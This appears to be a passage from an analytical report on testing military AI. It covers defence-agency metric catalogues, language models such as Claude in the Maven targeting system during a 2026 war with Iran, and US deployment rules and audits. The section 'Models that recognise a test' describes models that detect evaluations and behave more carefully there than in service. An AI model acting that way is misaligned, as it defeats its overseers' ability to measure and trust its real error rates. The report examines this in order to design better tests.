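All five entries under the heading "Safety Properties" have "None" as their metric. They cover self-protection against misuse and copying, autonomy, levels of autonomy in weapons, certification, and national sovereignty. Eight entries elsewhere in the catalogue are more useful to a safety team.

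| Property | What testers would measure | Unit | Could it decide a pass or fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Spread of repeated measurements under the same conditions | That of the measurement, such as metres | Yes, once the contract sets a limit |
| Reproducibility | How closely a rebuilt model matches the original | That of the result compared, or a grade | Only if the contract defines "similar" |
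| Testability | Whether testers can control the inputs, settings and simulated conditions | None | As a checklist |
| Robustness | Delays, errors and deviations under faults and simulated attacks | Seconds, number of errors | Only if someone lists the faults and attacks |
| Reliability | Five kinds of performance, including resistance to tampering | Mostly percentages | Only with five separate limits |
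| Availability | Share of time in working order | 0 to 1 | Yes, with a limit |
| Resilience | Average time to recover from an incident | Minutes or hours | Yes, with a limit |
| Stability | Change in how values are distributed | An index from 0 upwards | Yes, with a limit |

Even the entries with formulas need care. For availability the agency gives:

availability = average time to failure / (average time to failure + average time to recovery)

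A detector has an availability of 0.95 whether it runs for 95 hours and then fails for five hours, or runs for 19 minutes and then fails for one minute. A drone that relies on the detector to avoid other aircraft might or might not survive the short outages, but long and short outages need different safeguards. A classifier that runs all day and misses every medic could have an availability of 1 if the contract counts only crashes as failures.

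For stability, the agency recommends the population stability index, a statistic common in credit scoring:

index = the sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose a classifier reports a protected person in 5 percent of pictures, then in 10 percent after a small change to its training data. The population stability index for this change is 0.037. Credit analysts usually treat anything below 0.1 as stable, so a buyer who used that threshold would overlook the doubling.

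The data-balance entry defines balance as a property of a dataset but recommends F1, which measures a classifier. The class-balance formula from the Potsdam study would fit the definition better.

### Repeatable and wrong

The agency defines repeatability as the precision of measurements that the same operator takes at the same place, with the same equipment, within a short time. The entry takes its metric, the sample standard deviation of the measurements (with n − 1 in the denominator), from a paper on a clinical decision tool.

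Suppose two drones each estimate the distance to a parked vehicle five times. The true distance is 950 metres.

| | Readings (m) | Average (m) | Standard deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 1,012, 1,008, 1,010, 1,014, 1,006 | 1,010 | 3.2 |
| Drone B | 930, 970, 940, 960, 950 | 950 | 15.8 |

For drone A, the squared differences are 4, 4, 0, 16 and 16. They add up to 40, so the standard deviation is the square root of 40/4, or about 3.2 metres. If the contract allows a standard deviation of up to 10 metres, drone A passes and drone B fails. Yet drone A is off by at least 56 metres every time, while drone B is never off by more than 20 metres. A limit on repeatability therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the average error.

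Five readings are also very few. If the errors follow a normal distribution, drone A's true standard deviation could be anywhere from 1.9 to 9.1 metres. Thirty readings with the same result would narrow the range to between 2.5 and 4.3 metres.

A repeatability test has to include the camera and the scene, because repeating one stored picture would normally yield a standard deviation of zero, and the buyer would learn nothing. A perfectly repeatable classifier can still be wrong, for example by missing the same medic a hundred times in a row.

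### Building the same model twice

A model is reproducible if developers who repeat the same development process with the same data get the same results, or results that are similar by some stated criterion. The catalogue does not specify the criterion.

Suppose a supplier trains a target recogniser five times, changing only the random numbers that training starts from, and the versions find 96, 95, 97, 94 and 88 percent of targets. The average is 94 percent and the standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points. The worst version misses four times as many targets as the best.

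This matters more to an air force than to most civilian users. The agency expects that units may have to retrain a model overnight, for example after an enemy covers its missile batteries with branches. They may have time to test only one version by morning, and it could be the one that finds 88 percent.

A supplier can nearly eliminate the spread by fixing the random numbers as well. This is good practice because it lets an inspector rebuild the model and check the records, but it doesn't show how the next model will turn out when the data change.

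The catalogue's entry on testability lists what testers should be able to do: control the inputs, change the model's settings, control simulated conditions, and generate artificial data. It includes no numerical measure and is weak as a metric, but as a contract clause it could spare testers the long negotiations over access that US Air Force testers described.

### Grades instead of numbers

A grade can be a good measure if different people give the same system the same grade. The catalogue's best scale describes who controls a weapon.

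| Level | Who selects the target and starts the attack |
|---|---|
| L1 | A human does both |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses |
| L3 | A program selects and a human must approve |
| L4 | A program does both, and a human supervisor can abort |
| L5 | A program does both without further human involvement |

A ministry could require "no higher than L3", and most reviewers would agree on whether a given design complied. Yet this is one of the entries whose metric is "None". The levels cannot be meaningfully averaged because the distance between them is not fixed. A low level also does not make a weapon safe if the human approves everything.

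The entries with graded metrics are vaguer. For transparency, the agency lists five factors, including documentation and bias analysis, but gives no scale or weights. For explainability, someone must first write a set of standard questions, and assessors then estimate how well a piece of information answers them.

A buyer can test such a grade by having two assessors work separately. Suppose they each grade 50 systems, call 40 "adequate" and 10 "poor", and agree on 40 of the 50. That is 80 percent agreement, but assessors who handed out the same grades at random would agree 68 percent of the time. A standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

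kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. One assessor calls ten systems poor, and the other calls five of those ten adequate. A supplier whose contract depended on that grade could reasonably dispute it.

### Properties that conflict

A buyer cannot maximise every property at once, because some of them conflict. The agency notes that the tight limits on computing power in embedded systems, such as those in vehicles, may reduce explainability. Transparency requires telling users about a system's design and training data, which conflicts with the need to keep such details from an enemy for self-protection. Defences against tampering can also make a model perform worse at its ordinary tasks.

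Suppose a recogniser finds 95 percent of targets in ordinary pictures and 40 percent in pictures that an enemy has tampered with. A hardened version finds 90 and 75 percent. If the enemy tampers with a share *q* of the pictures, the two miss these percentages of targets:

ordinary version = 5 + 55q

hardened version = 10 + 15q

The hardened version is better once *q* exceeds 12.5 percent. Before the war nobody knows *q*, and during it the enemy chooses it.

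The catalogue has no rule for settling such conflicts. The main paper's guidance on assessing the effects of AI usually puts human life and safety ahead of cost and operations. This helps when only one side of a conflict involves safety, but here both kinds of missed target may lead to deaths.

### Attack and accident

The agency's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025) separates security risks from safety risks. Security risks come from attackers, who may alter a model's inputs (evasion), corrupt its training data (poisoning), or query it to learn how it works (oracle attacks). Safety risks come from malfunctions, human error or bad design, and can harm people, equipment or the environment.

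The two need different evidence because an operational profile does not cover an enemy who, after an oracle attack, may be able to choose when to degrade the system.

When an enemy hides missile batteries under branches, the detector receives images unlike its training data. The annex lists this as data drift, but here the enemy caused it on purpose. An appendix to the main paper assigns accidental hazards to safety and hostile ones to survivability, which the paper treats as a matter for the mission. Under that rule, the death of a pilot whose detector missed a hidden battery might be left out of the safety assessment. Ministries may divide the paperwork this way, but the official who releases the aircraft needs to see both parts.

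The annex describes 18 risks and lists the likely damage, properties to measure and safeguards for each. Only 13 of the catalogue's properties appear there, and accuracy and repeatability are missing. Explainability is listed for nine risks, so assessing half of the risks depends partly on a graded judgement. For evasion attacks, the annex recommends measuring explainability and reliability but not robustness, although the instruction to simulate attacks is in the robustness entry. A team that followed the reliability entry closely would still test for tampering.

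### Why better metrics may not bring reliability

The reliability entry takes its five tests from an article that warns against relying on such tests too readily. CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, summarises research by a Stanford laboratory that the center funded. The researchers evaluated more than 500 models on three tasks: recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images, and identifying land use from satellite pictures. They measured each model's

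- performance on data like its training data
- performance on slightly different data
- ability to flag very different data
- calibration
- resistance to deliberate tampering.

Almost every change to the training improved only one of the five properties. For example, adding edited copies of pictures helped with slightly different data but did not clearly improve calibration or the flagging of unfamiliar inputs. The researchers concluded that unmeasured properties, including real-world performance, might not improve either.

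The main exception was pre-training, in which developers start from a model that has already learned a loosely related task. It raised a combined reliability score by more than 10 percent but slightly reduced performance on familiar data. A buyer also may not know what data someone else's model was trained on, or whether the model contains a hidden flaw that an enemy can trigger.

The study, which covers three civilian image tasks, is good evidence that one metric cannot substitute for another, but not that the metrics are useless. The researchers were also hopeful that, if the metrics are largely unrelated, developers can improve them one at a time without worsening the others. Doing so would produce a reliable system if the list of metrics were complete, but no one can establish that for a weapon.

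Newer work on AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, supports the same conclusion. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) applied twelve metrics to 14 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. Princeton University's summary adds that recent models had become better calibrated but, in some cases, worse at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't. In *New Paper*, a post about the study, the researchers say their choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running any experiments. They also acknowledge that reliability may matter less if accuracy gets high enough.

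CSET advises deciding which aspects of reliability matter for each use, rather than relying on a single specification or test. A catalogue suits this advice fairly well if buyers treat its entries as templates to fill in.

### Filling in the blanks

For the drones that estimate distance, a completed repeatability entry might look like this.

| What the catalogue leaves open | What the contract could say |
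|---|---|
| Quantity | Standard deviation of the distance, and average error |
| Conditions | Parked vehicles at about one kilometre, by day, in clear air |
| Amount of testing | 30 readings for each of 20 vehicles |
| Limits | 10 metres for each quantity, for every vehicle |
| Tester | A government range, using software the supplier cannot alter |
| After a failure | The supplier repairs the system and repeats the whole test |

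Drone A would now fail on average error, and Drone B would still fail on its spread. The ministry would have to decide whether it really needs 10 metres. Suppliers also learn before bidding what they will have to prove, and two ministries that complete an entry in the same way could accept the same test results. The agency already has a network of more than 300 military test centres and recommends identifying those that can test AI.

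There is no public sign that a ministry has used the catalogue to accept or reject a system. The main paper applies it to a hypothetical decision aid that helps choose weapons against several threats at once, but it only labels accuracy an opportunity and reliability a risk, and measures neither. The European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a forum in Tallinn in November 2025 that stressed trustworthy AI and robust testing frameworks. An agency list of publications up to 6 January 2026 shows no new edition of the paper or the catalogue.

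The agency also plans a study of generative AI. None of the 47 entries specifically covers a model that invents facts, and the main paper recommends a separate evaluation framework for language models used for tasks such as mission planning and threat analysis.

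## Language models in targeting and release under a 30-day deadline

A target recogniser performs one task, so testers can define correct answers in advance. A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people can then ask it for almost anything in ordinary language. In 2026 the US military used Claude, a model of this kind from the American company Anthropic, in the software that helps it find and rank targets.

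The same language model may be used to summarise supply reports and to rank targets, so it has no single operational profile. There is also no single correct answer to test its output against, since forty intelligence reports can be summarised well in many ways, and two experts may rank the same ten targets differently. AI companies release new versions several times a year, and a test result applies only to the version tested. The companies usually do not disclose their training data.

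Existing release rules are poorly suited to general-purpose language models. Army materiel release covers a system in its intended form, fit and function, but a general-purpose model has no fixed function to specify. The Pentagon's 2025 test guidebook defers generative AI to a later edition.

### Claude and Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, a software platform from the contractor Palantir, puts drone video, satellite images, radar and written reports on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works. Image-recognition models draw boxes around possible targets. A user picks one, compares the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, and orders the strike from the same screen. Language models let users question the data in plain words, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses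 of action. Palantir brought the language model Claude onto classified networks under a partnership it announced in November 2024. The platform's uses keep growing and include logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

In early 2026 the United States fought a 38-day air war against Iran. Most of the published figures on Maven's role in it come from Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, which quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, and a spokesperson.

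| Published figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours | How many of them Claude suggested or ranked |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | How often an approval depended on a model's output |
| Use up 89 percent on classified networks and 38 percent on unclassified ones, month to month | Which tasks grew |
| About 20 billion tokens in a day at one point | How much of that text a person read |

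Sources differ on what the figure of 1,000 targets counts. CSIS reports that the military struck 1,000 targets with Maven's help, and Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) also counts targets hit. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. The Decoder, summarising the Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates, and ranked them. The safer reading is that the system, of which Claude is one part, suggested hundreds of targets.

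A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, so 20 billion tokens a day comes to 250,000 per user, or nearly 190,000 words. Nobody reads that much in a day, so most of the text must have passed between documents, models and other programs.

These figures measure use, not errors. On the first day of the war, strikes killed at least 175 people at a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because of outdated intelligence. Breaking Defense does not connect a language model to those strikes. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, critics blame over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths, while the White House claims every target was legitimate. Stanley says his office tests its algorithms diligently. Without published error rates, outsiders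 cannot judge between these claims.

The supplier can also change for reasons unrelated to test results. Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is challenging in court, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from Claude within six months. If another model replaces Claude, Maven's map and buttons can stay the same, but testers have to measure every task again.

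### Counting errors in free text

Suppose an analyst gives a model the file on a building and asks whether the building is a military headquarters. Testers could measure the model and its users in five ways.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Invented facts | Claims that no document in the file supports / answers |
| Weighted error | Total cost of all errors / answers |
| Consistency | Pairs of reworded questions that get the same answer / all pairs |
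| Appropriate refusal | Unanswerable questions the model declines / all unanswerable questions |
| Over-reliance | Wrong recommendations that operators accept / all wrong recommendations they receive |

To count invented facts, graders split each answer into separate claims and look for each claim in the file. If 200 answers contain ten claims each and 40 claims have no support, the model invents 0.2 facts per answer, or 2 percent of its claims. If the inventions are independent, about 18 percent of answers contain at least one. If they cluster, all 40 could be in four answers, so a report should also give the share of answers affected. A model can lower its count per answer by writing less, and its rate per claim by adding safe remarks.

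A model can be dangerously wrong without inventing anything. If an old report in the file describes a building as a barracks, but the building has since become a school, a model that repeats the report makes a false claim that has a source. Testers therefore need to count false claims that the file supports as well as invented ones, which requires knowledge from outside the file. They also need to count important omissions, such as a summary that leaves out a school next door to the target.

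Weighting errors by severity can change which of two models scores better. Model A makes 40 errors in 200 answers. Of these, 38 are trivial and have a weight of 1 each, while two could get civilians killed and have a weight of 1,000 each, so its average loss is about 10.2 per answer. Model B makes 80 errors in 200 answers, all trivial, and has an average loss of 0.4. As with the Army's safety score, the result depends on who sets the weights. It also depends on the task, because a wrong date is trivial in a travel claim but may be deadly if it records when someone last checked that a building was empty. Model A's average is also uncertain because it depends heavily on just two grave errors, which are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 800 answers to one in 28.

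### Rewording the question, and declining to answer

A language model should give compatible answers when analysts ask "Is this a headquarters?" and "What is this building for?" about the same file. If ten wordings of the question produce eight answers of "headquarters" and two of "clinic", 29 of the 45 pairs of answers agree, so consistency is 64 percent. Like repeatability, consistency should be reported with an accuracy score.

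For a ranked list, testers can use Kendall's tau, a standard statistic for comparing two orderings:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Swapping two adjacent targets in a list of five reverses one of its ten pairs, so Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8. Tau is the same whether rewording the request swaps the top two targets or the bottom two, but for a unit with one aircraft available, only the swap at the top changes what it bombs. Testers should therefore also record how often the top target changes. They should repeat the test with the documents in a different order.

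When the file does not contain the answer, the model's response should state this. A test of this must include questions with and without answers in the file. The results here are invented.

| | Model answers | Model declines |
|---|---|---|
| The file contains the answer (400 questions) | 360 | 40 |
| The file does not (100 questions) | 30 | 70 |

The model declines 70 percent of the unanswerable questions and 10 percent of the answerable ones. Testers have to report both rates, as they do with recall and the false-alarm rate.

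The most quoted published scores are out of date. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, an April 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, and to up to 94 percent of questions about things that do not exist. Those models have since been replaced several times, and the benchmark mostly tests recall from training, whereas an analyst using Maven can supply the documents. A more recent warning is the Princeton finding that some newer models had become worse at predicting which tasks they would solve. Such a model will decline some questions it could answer and answer some it should decline.

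A model may also refuse a task because its supplier's rules forbid it. In its January strategy, the Pentagon demands models free of usage restrictions that limit lawful military work. Testers should record the reason for each refusal, since training a model to refuse less could also make it less likely to report that evidence is missing.

### Operators who accept wrong advice

In Maven, a person approves each strike, so a model's error does harm only if that person accepts it. Kane and Chaudhry point out that language models write fluently and supply precise coordinates, which encourages users to defer to them. Earlier research found that users may follow a machine's advice more often than a person's.

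A team can measure operators' over-reliance on a language model by giving them cases with known answers and mixing wrong recommendations in with the right ones. If operators accept 20 of 50 wrong recommendations, the over-reliance rate is 40 percent. A second group should judge the same cases without any advice. If that group makes the same mistakes 10 percent of the time, the advice accounts for the other 30 percentage points. The team also has to count the right recommendations that operators reject, because operators who reject every recommendation would have an over-reliance rate of zero.

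The two error rates combine:

wrong targets approved = targets recommended × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones accepted

If a model proposes 1,000 targets, 2 percent of them are wrong, and operators accept 40 percent of the wrong ones, they approve eight wrong targets. If a new version is wrong only 0.5 percent of the time, but operators trust it so much that they accept 90 percent of its mistakes, they approve 4.5 wrong targets per 1,000. A test of the model alone would show that its error rate fell by three quarters, but not that wrong approvals fell by less than half.

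The trial has to resemble the operators' real work. People who know that half the advice is wrong will be on their guard, but at a realistic error rate of 2 percent, a team needs 2,500 cases to include 50 with wrong advice. Operators also need to work at wartime speed. CSIS cites exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If 20 people each worked 12 hours and did nothing else, 1,000 targets a day would leave about 14 minutes of one person's time for each target. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a rate of 5,000 a day, which would leave less than three minutes. Central Command surely had more than 20 people, but a trial that gives each operator an hour per target would not test them at wartime speed.

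### Models that recognise a test

AI companies have reported that some of their models recognise test scenarios, occasionally remark on it in their written reasoning, and may behave differently as a result. Military tests are probably easy to spot, since exercises often use invented countries and tidy files. A model that notices a test can check its sources more carefully, decline more often or follow instructions more strictly, but noticing the test does not give it more factual knowledge.

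With *r* for the share of test cases that the model recognises:

measured error = r × (error when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) × (error when it does not)

If a model recognises three-quarters of the cases in a test as test cases, and makes dangerous errors in 1 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, its measured error rate is 2 percent. In service, where there are no test cases to recognise, the rate is 5 percent. The testers could correct for this if they knew the share of test cases the model recognised, but a model can recognise a test without saying so in its output.

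A test is harder for a new model to recognise if it uses real requests, so one option is to run the model on the same live requests as the old one, hide its answers from operators, and grade them afterwards. A model may also have seen published test questions during training, a problem that hidden questions avoid. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a July scheme by the US standards agency that grades models on exclusive data. This should prevent memorised answers, but a model could still detect that it is being tested.

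### Thirty days, and a board that can waive tests

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy signed by its secretary, Pete Hegseth. It directs the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. Kane and Chaudhry describe it as a requirement to adopt new models within 30 days, which goes a little further than the text. The strategy requires the office and suppliers to make adoption possible in that time, but does not require commanders to switch.

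Hegseth also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute. This could in principle include many of the department's own safety requirements, such as tests required only by a military standard or instruction. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers or replace a waived test with another check. In a speech quoted by Air University, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

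Under the strategy, the AI office must measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on use and mission impact. The office must also set benchmarks for "model objectivity". The required metrics do not include an error rate, though the office could count wrong strikes under mission impact. Use is an awkward measure of success for a targeting aid, because operators who accept all its suggestions will probably use it heavily.

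By the rule for failure-free trials, showing that a model makes fewer than one dangerous error in 1,000 answers requires about 3,000 answers with no dangerous errors. If an expert takes 15 minutes to grade each answer, grading takes 750 hours, which five people could complete in just under four weeks, within the 30-day deadline. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take them about nine months. Another language model could grade the answers overnight, but it might miss the same errors as the model under test.

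The team can test an update faster by keeping the 3,000 questions and the graded answers, running the new version on the questions, and grading only the answers whose meaning has changed. If a tenth have changed, grading takes 75 hours, or about two days for five people. The old grades remain useful as long as the questions stay secret and still resemble the work.

According to Kane and Chaudhry, on 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of companies supplying models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. If each company releases four models a year, the Pentagon will have a new one to evaluate every 11 days on average.

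### The June memorandum and the 2026 act

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the previous administration's policy on AI in national security. The memorandum has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The assurance pillar requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to apply rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

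The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, so someone still has to write down what a general model is required to do in each task.

President Trump gave the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard test methods for AI in national security. That period ended in early October. White House officials review the methods, which are published only "where appropriate", so suppliers and outside researchers may never see them. Within the same 120 days, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies had to revise their buying procedures to bring in the most advanced models quickly.

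Another clause requires that contracts or other means prevent a company from materially modifying a model the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps testers because a supplier should not then be able to replace the version that passed the tests with an untested one.

Commentators disagree about the memorandum's direction. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious approach. Kane and Chaudhry see another push for speed, and object that the memorandum provides no money for assurance. They also say the memorandum sets a one-month deadline for new models, but its public text contains no such deadline. The 30-day deadline comes from the January strategy.

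Congress has set a slower timetable in the annual defence authorisation act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires a team from across the department to write a standard framework for assessing AI models.

| Deadline | What the act requires |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The team exists |
| 1 January 2027 | The department has named organisations to lead on each area of use |
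| 1 June 2027 | The team has finished the framework, with performance standards and test procedures |
| 1 January 2028 | The department has assessed all its major AI systems |

A major system has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or other department functions, and affects an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm. Maven very probably qualifies. The team must also match the depth of assessment to the risk of each use, which the January strategy does not do.

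The act sets no performance thresholds. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, find this understandable, because statutory thresholds would soon be out of date and hard to change. They are more worried about the schedule, since companies release new models many times a year, and about powerful systems with fewer than 500 users, which the required assessments do not cover.

The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the assessment, because a statute requires it. The tests inside the framework would be the department's own rules, so the board could probably waive those. Section 1061 requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days whenever it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. Lawfare notes that section 6603 calls for risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies.

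The office that must get new models into service within 30 days also leads the team that decides how to assess them. The office, formerly the CDAO, became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reports that experts want it to publish more about its work, as it did under its old name.

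### Ten projects under audit

In its October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, Congress's watchdog GAO examined how well the department follows its own principles for "responsible AI". The principles include six tenets from a 2021 memo, on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services, Special Operations Command and two intelligence agencies, and asked each about one project. The projects included automatic target recognition, a weapon for detecting camouflaged targets, and AI agents.

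The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). That was before the January strategy and the war with Iran, so the answers describe practice before the 30-day rule existed.

| Question | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Did any requirements match the responsible-AI tenets? | Four said none did |
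| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |

The six offices in the first row that found risks may have looked harder than the four that found none, and any weapon that recognises targets has some risks. The third row is more worrying, because monitoring is the main way to discover errors that tests missed. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told Eisner that some projects were at an early stage and most had taken at least first steps towards the tenets.

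GAO warns that ten projects cannot represent the department, which reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026 and probably has more. Even if the ten had been a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a department-wide share anywhere from 12 to 74 percent.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) includes two answers that bear directly on language models. An Air Force respondent complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. A Marine Corps respondent reported that the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where Maven's most sensitive work takes place.

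The council that coordinates responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because its members were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. By February 2026 the responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The auditors recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had carried out neither by 22 October. An earlier audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), found that the department did not systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases, so if one office negotiates a good testing clause with a supplier, the next may have to draft its own without that example.

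These audits check whether people, committees and procedures are in place. They do not measure how often any of the ten systems was wrong.

### The price of waiting

Hegseth argues that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". An enemy with better software may find American troops first, and an old model also makes errors. Stanley argues that people and machines checking each other will make fewer mistakes than either would alone. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the policy but also think that many of the barriers should have been removed long ago.

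They reply that haste can defeat its own purpose, because operators will learn to distrust and work around a model if nobody has mapped how it fails. They also report that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, so weak testing was not the only obstacle.

A rough calculation can show when a month of testing is worth the delay. In this example, the old version is assumed to make a dangerous error in 1 percent of answers, and a unit asks for 1,000 answers a day. If the new version's rate is 0.5 percent, delaying its release by a month leads to 150 extra errors. If its rate is 2 percent, releasing it immediately leads to 300 extra errors over the same month. Waiting therefore results in fewer expected errors when the chance that the new version is worse exceeds one in three.

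For a routine update from a supplier with a good record, that chance may well be lower, and two days of grading the changed answers would reduce the uncertainty further. The case for speed is much weaker when a model is first used for targeting, or replaces a different company's model, because nobody has earlier grades to compare it with. A single 30-day deadline for every task doesn't account for this difference. The department could use a new version to draft supply reports within days, but keep it away from the target list until experts have graded its answers on real target files.
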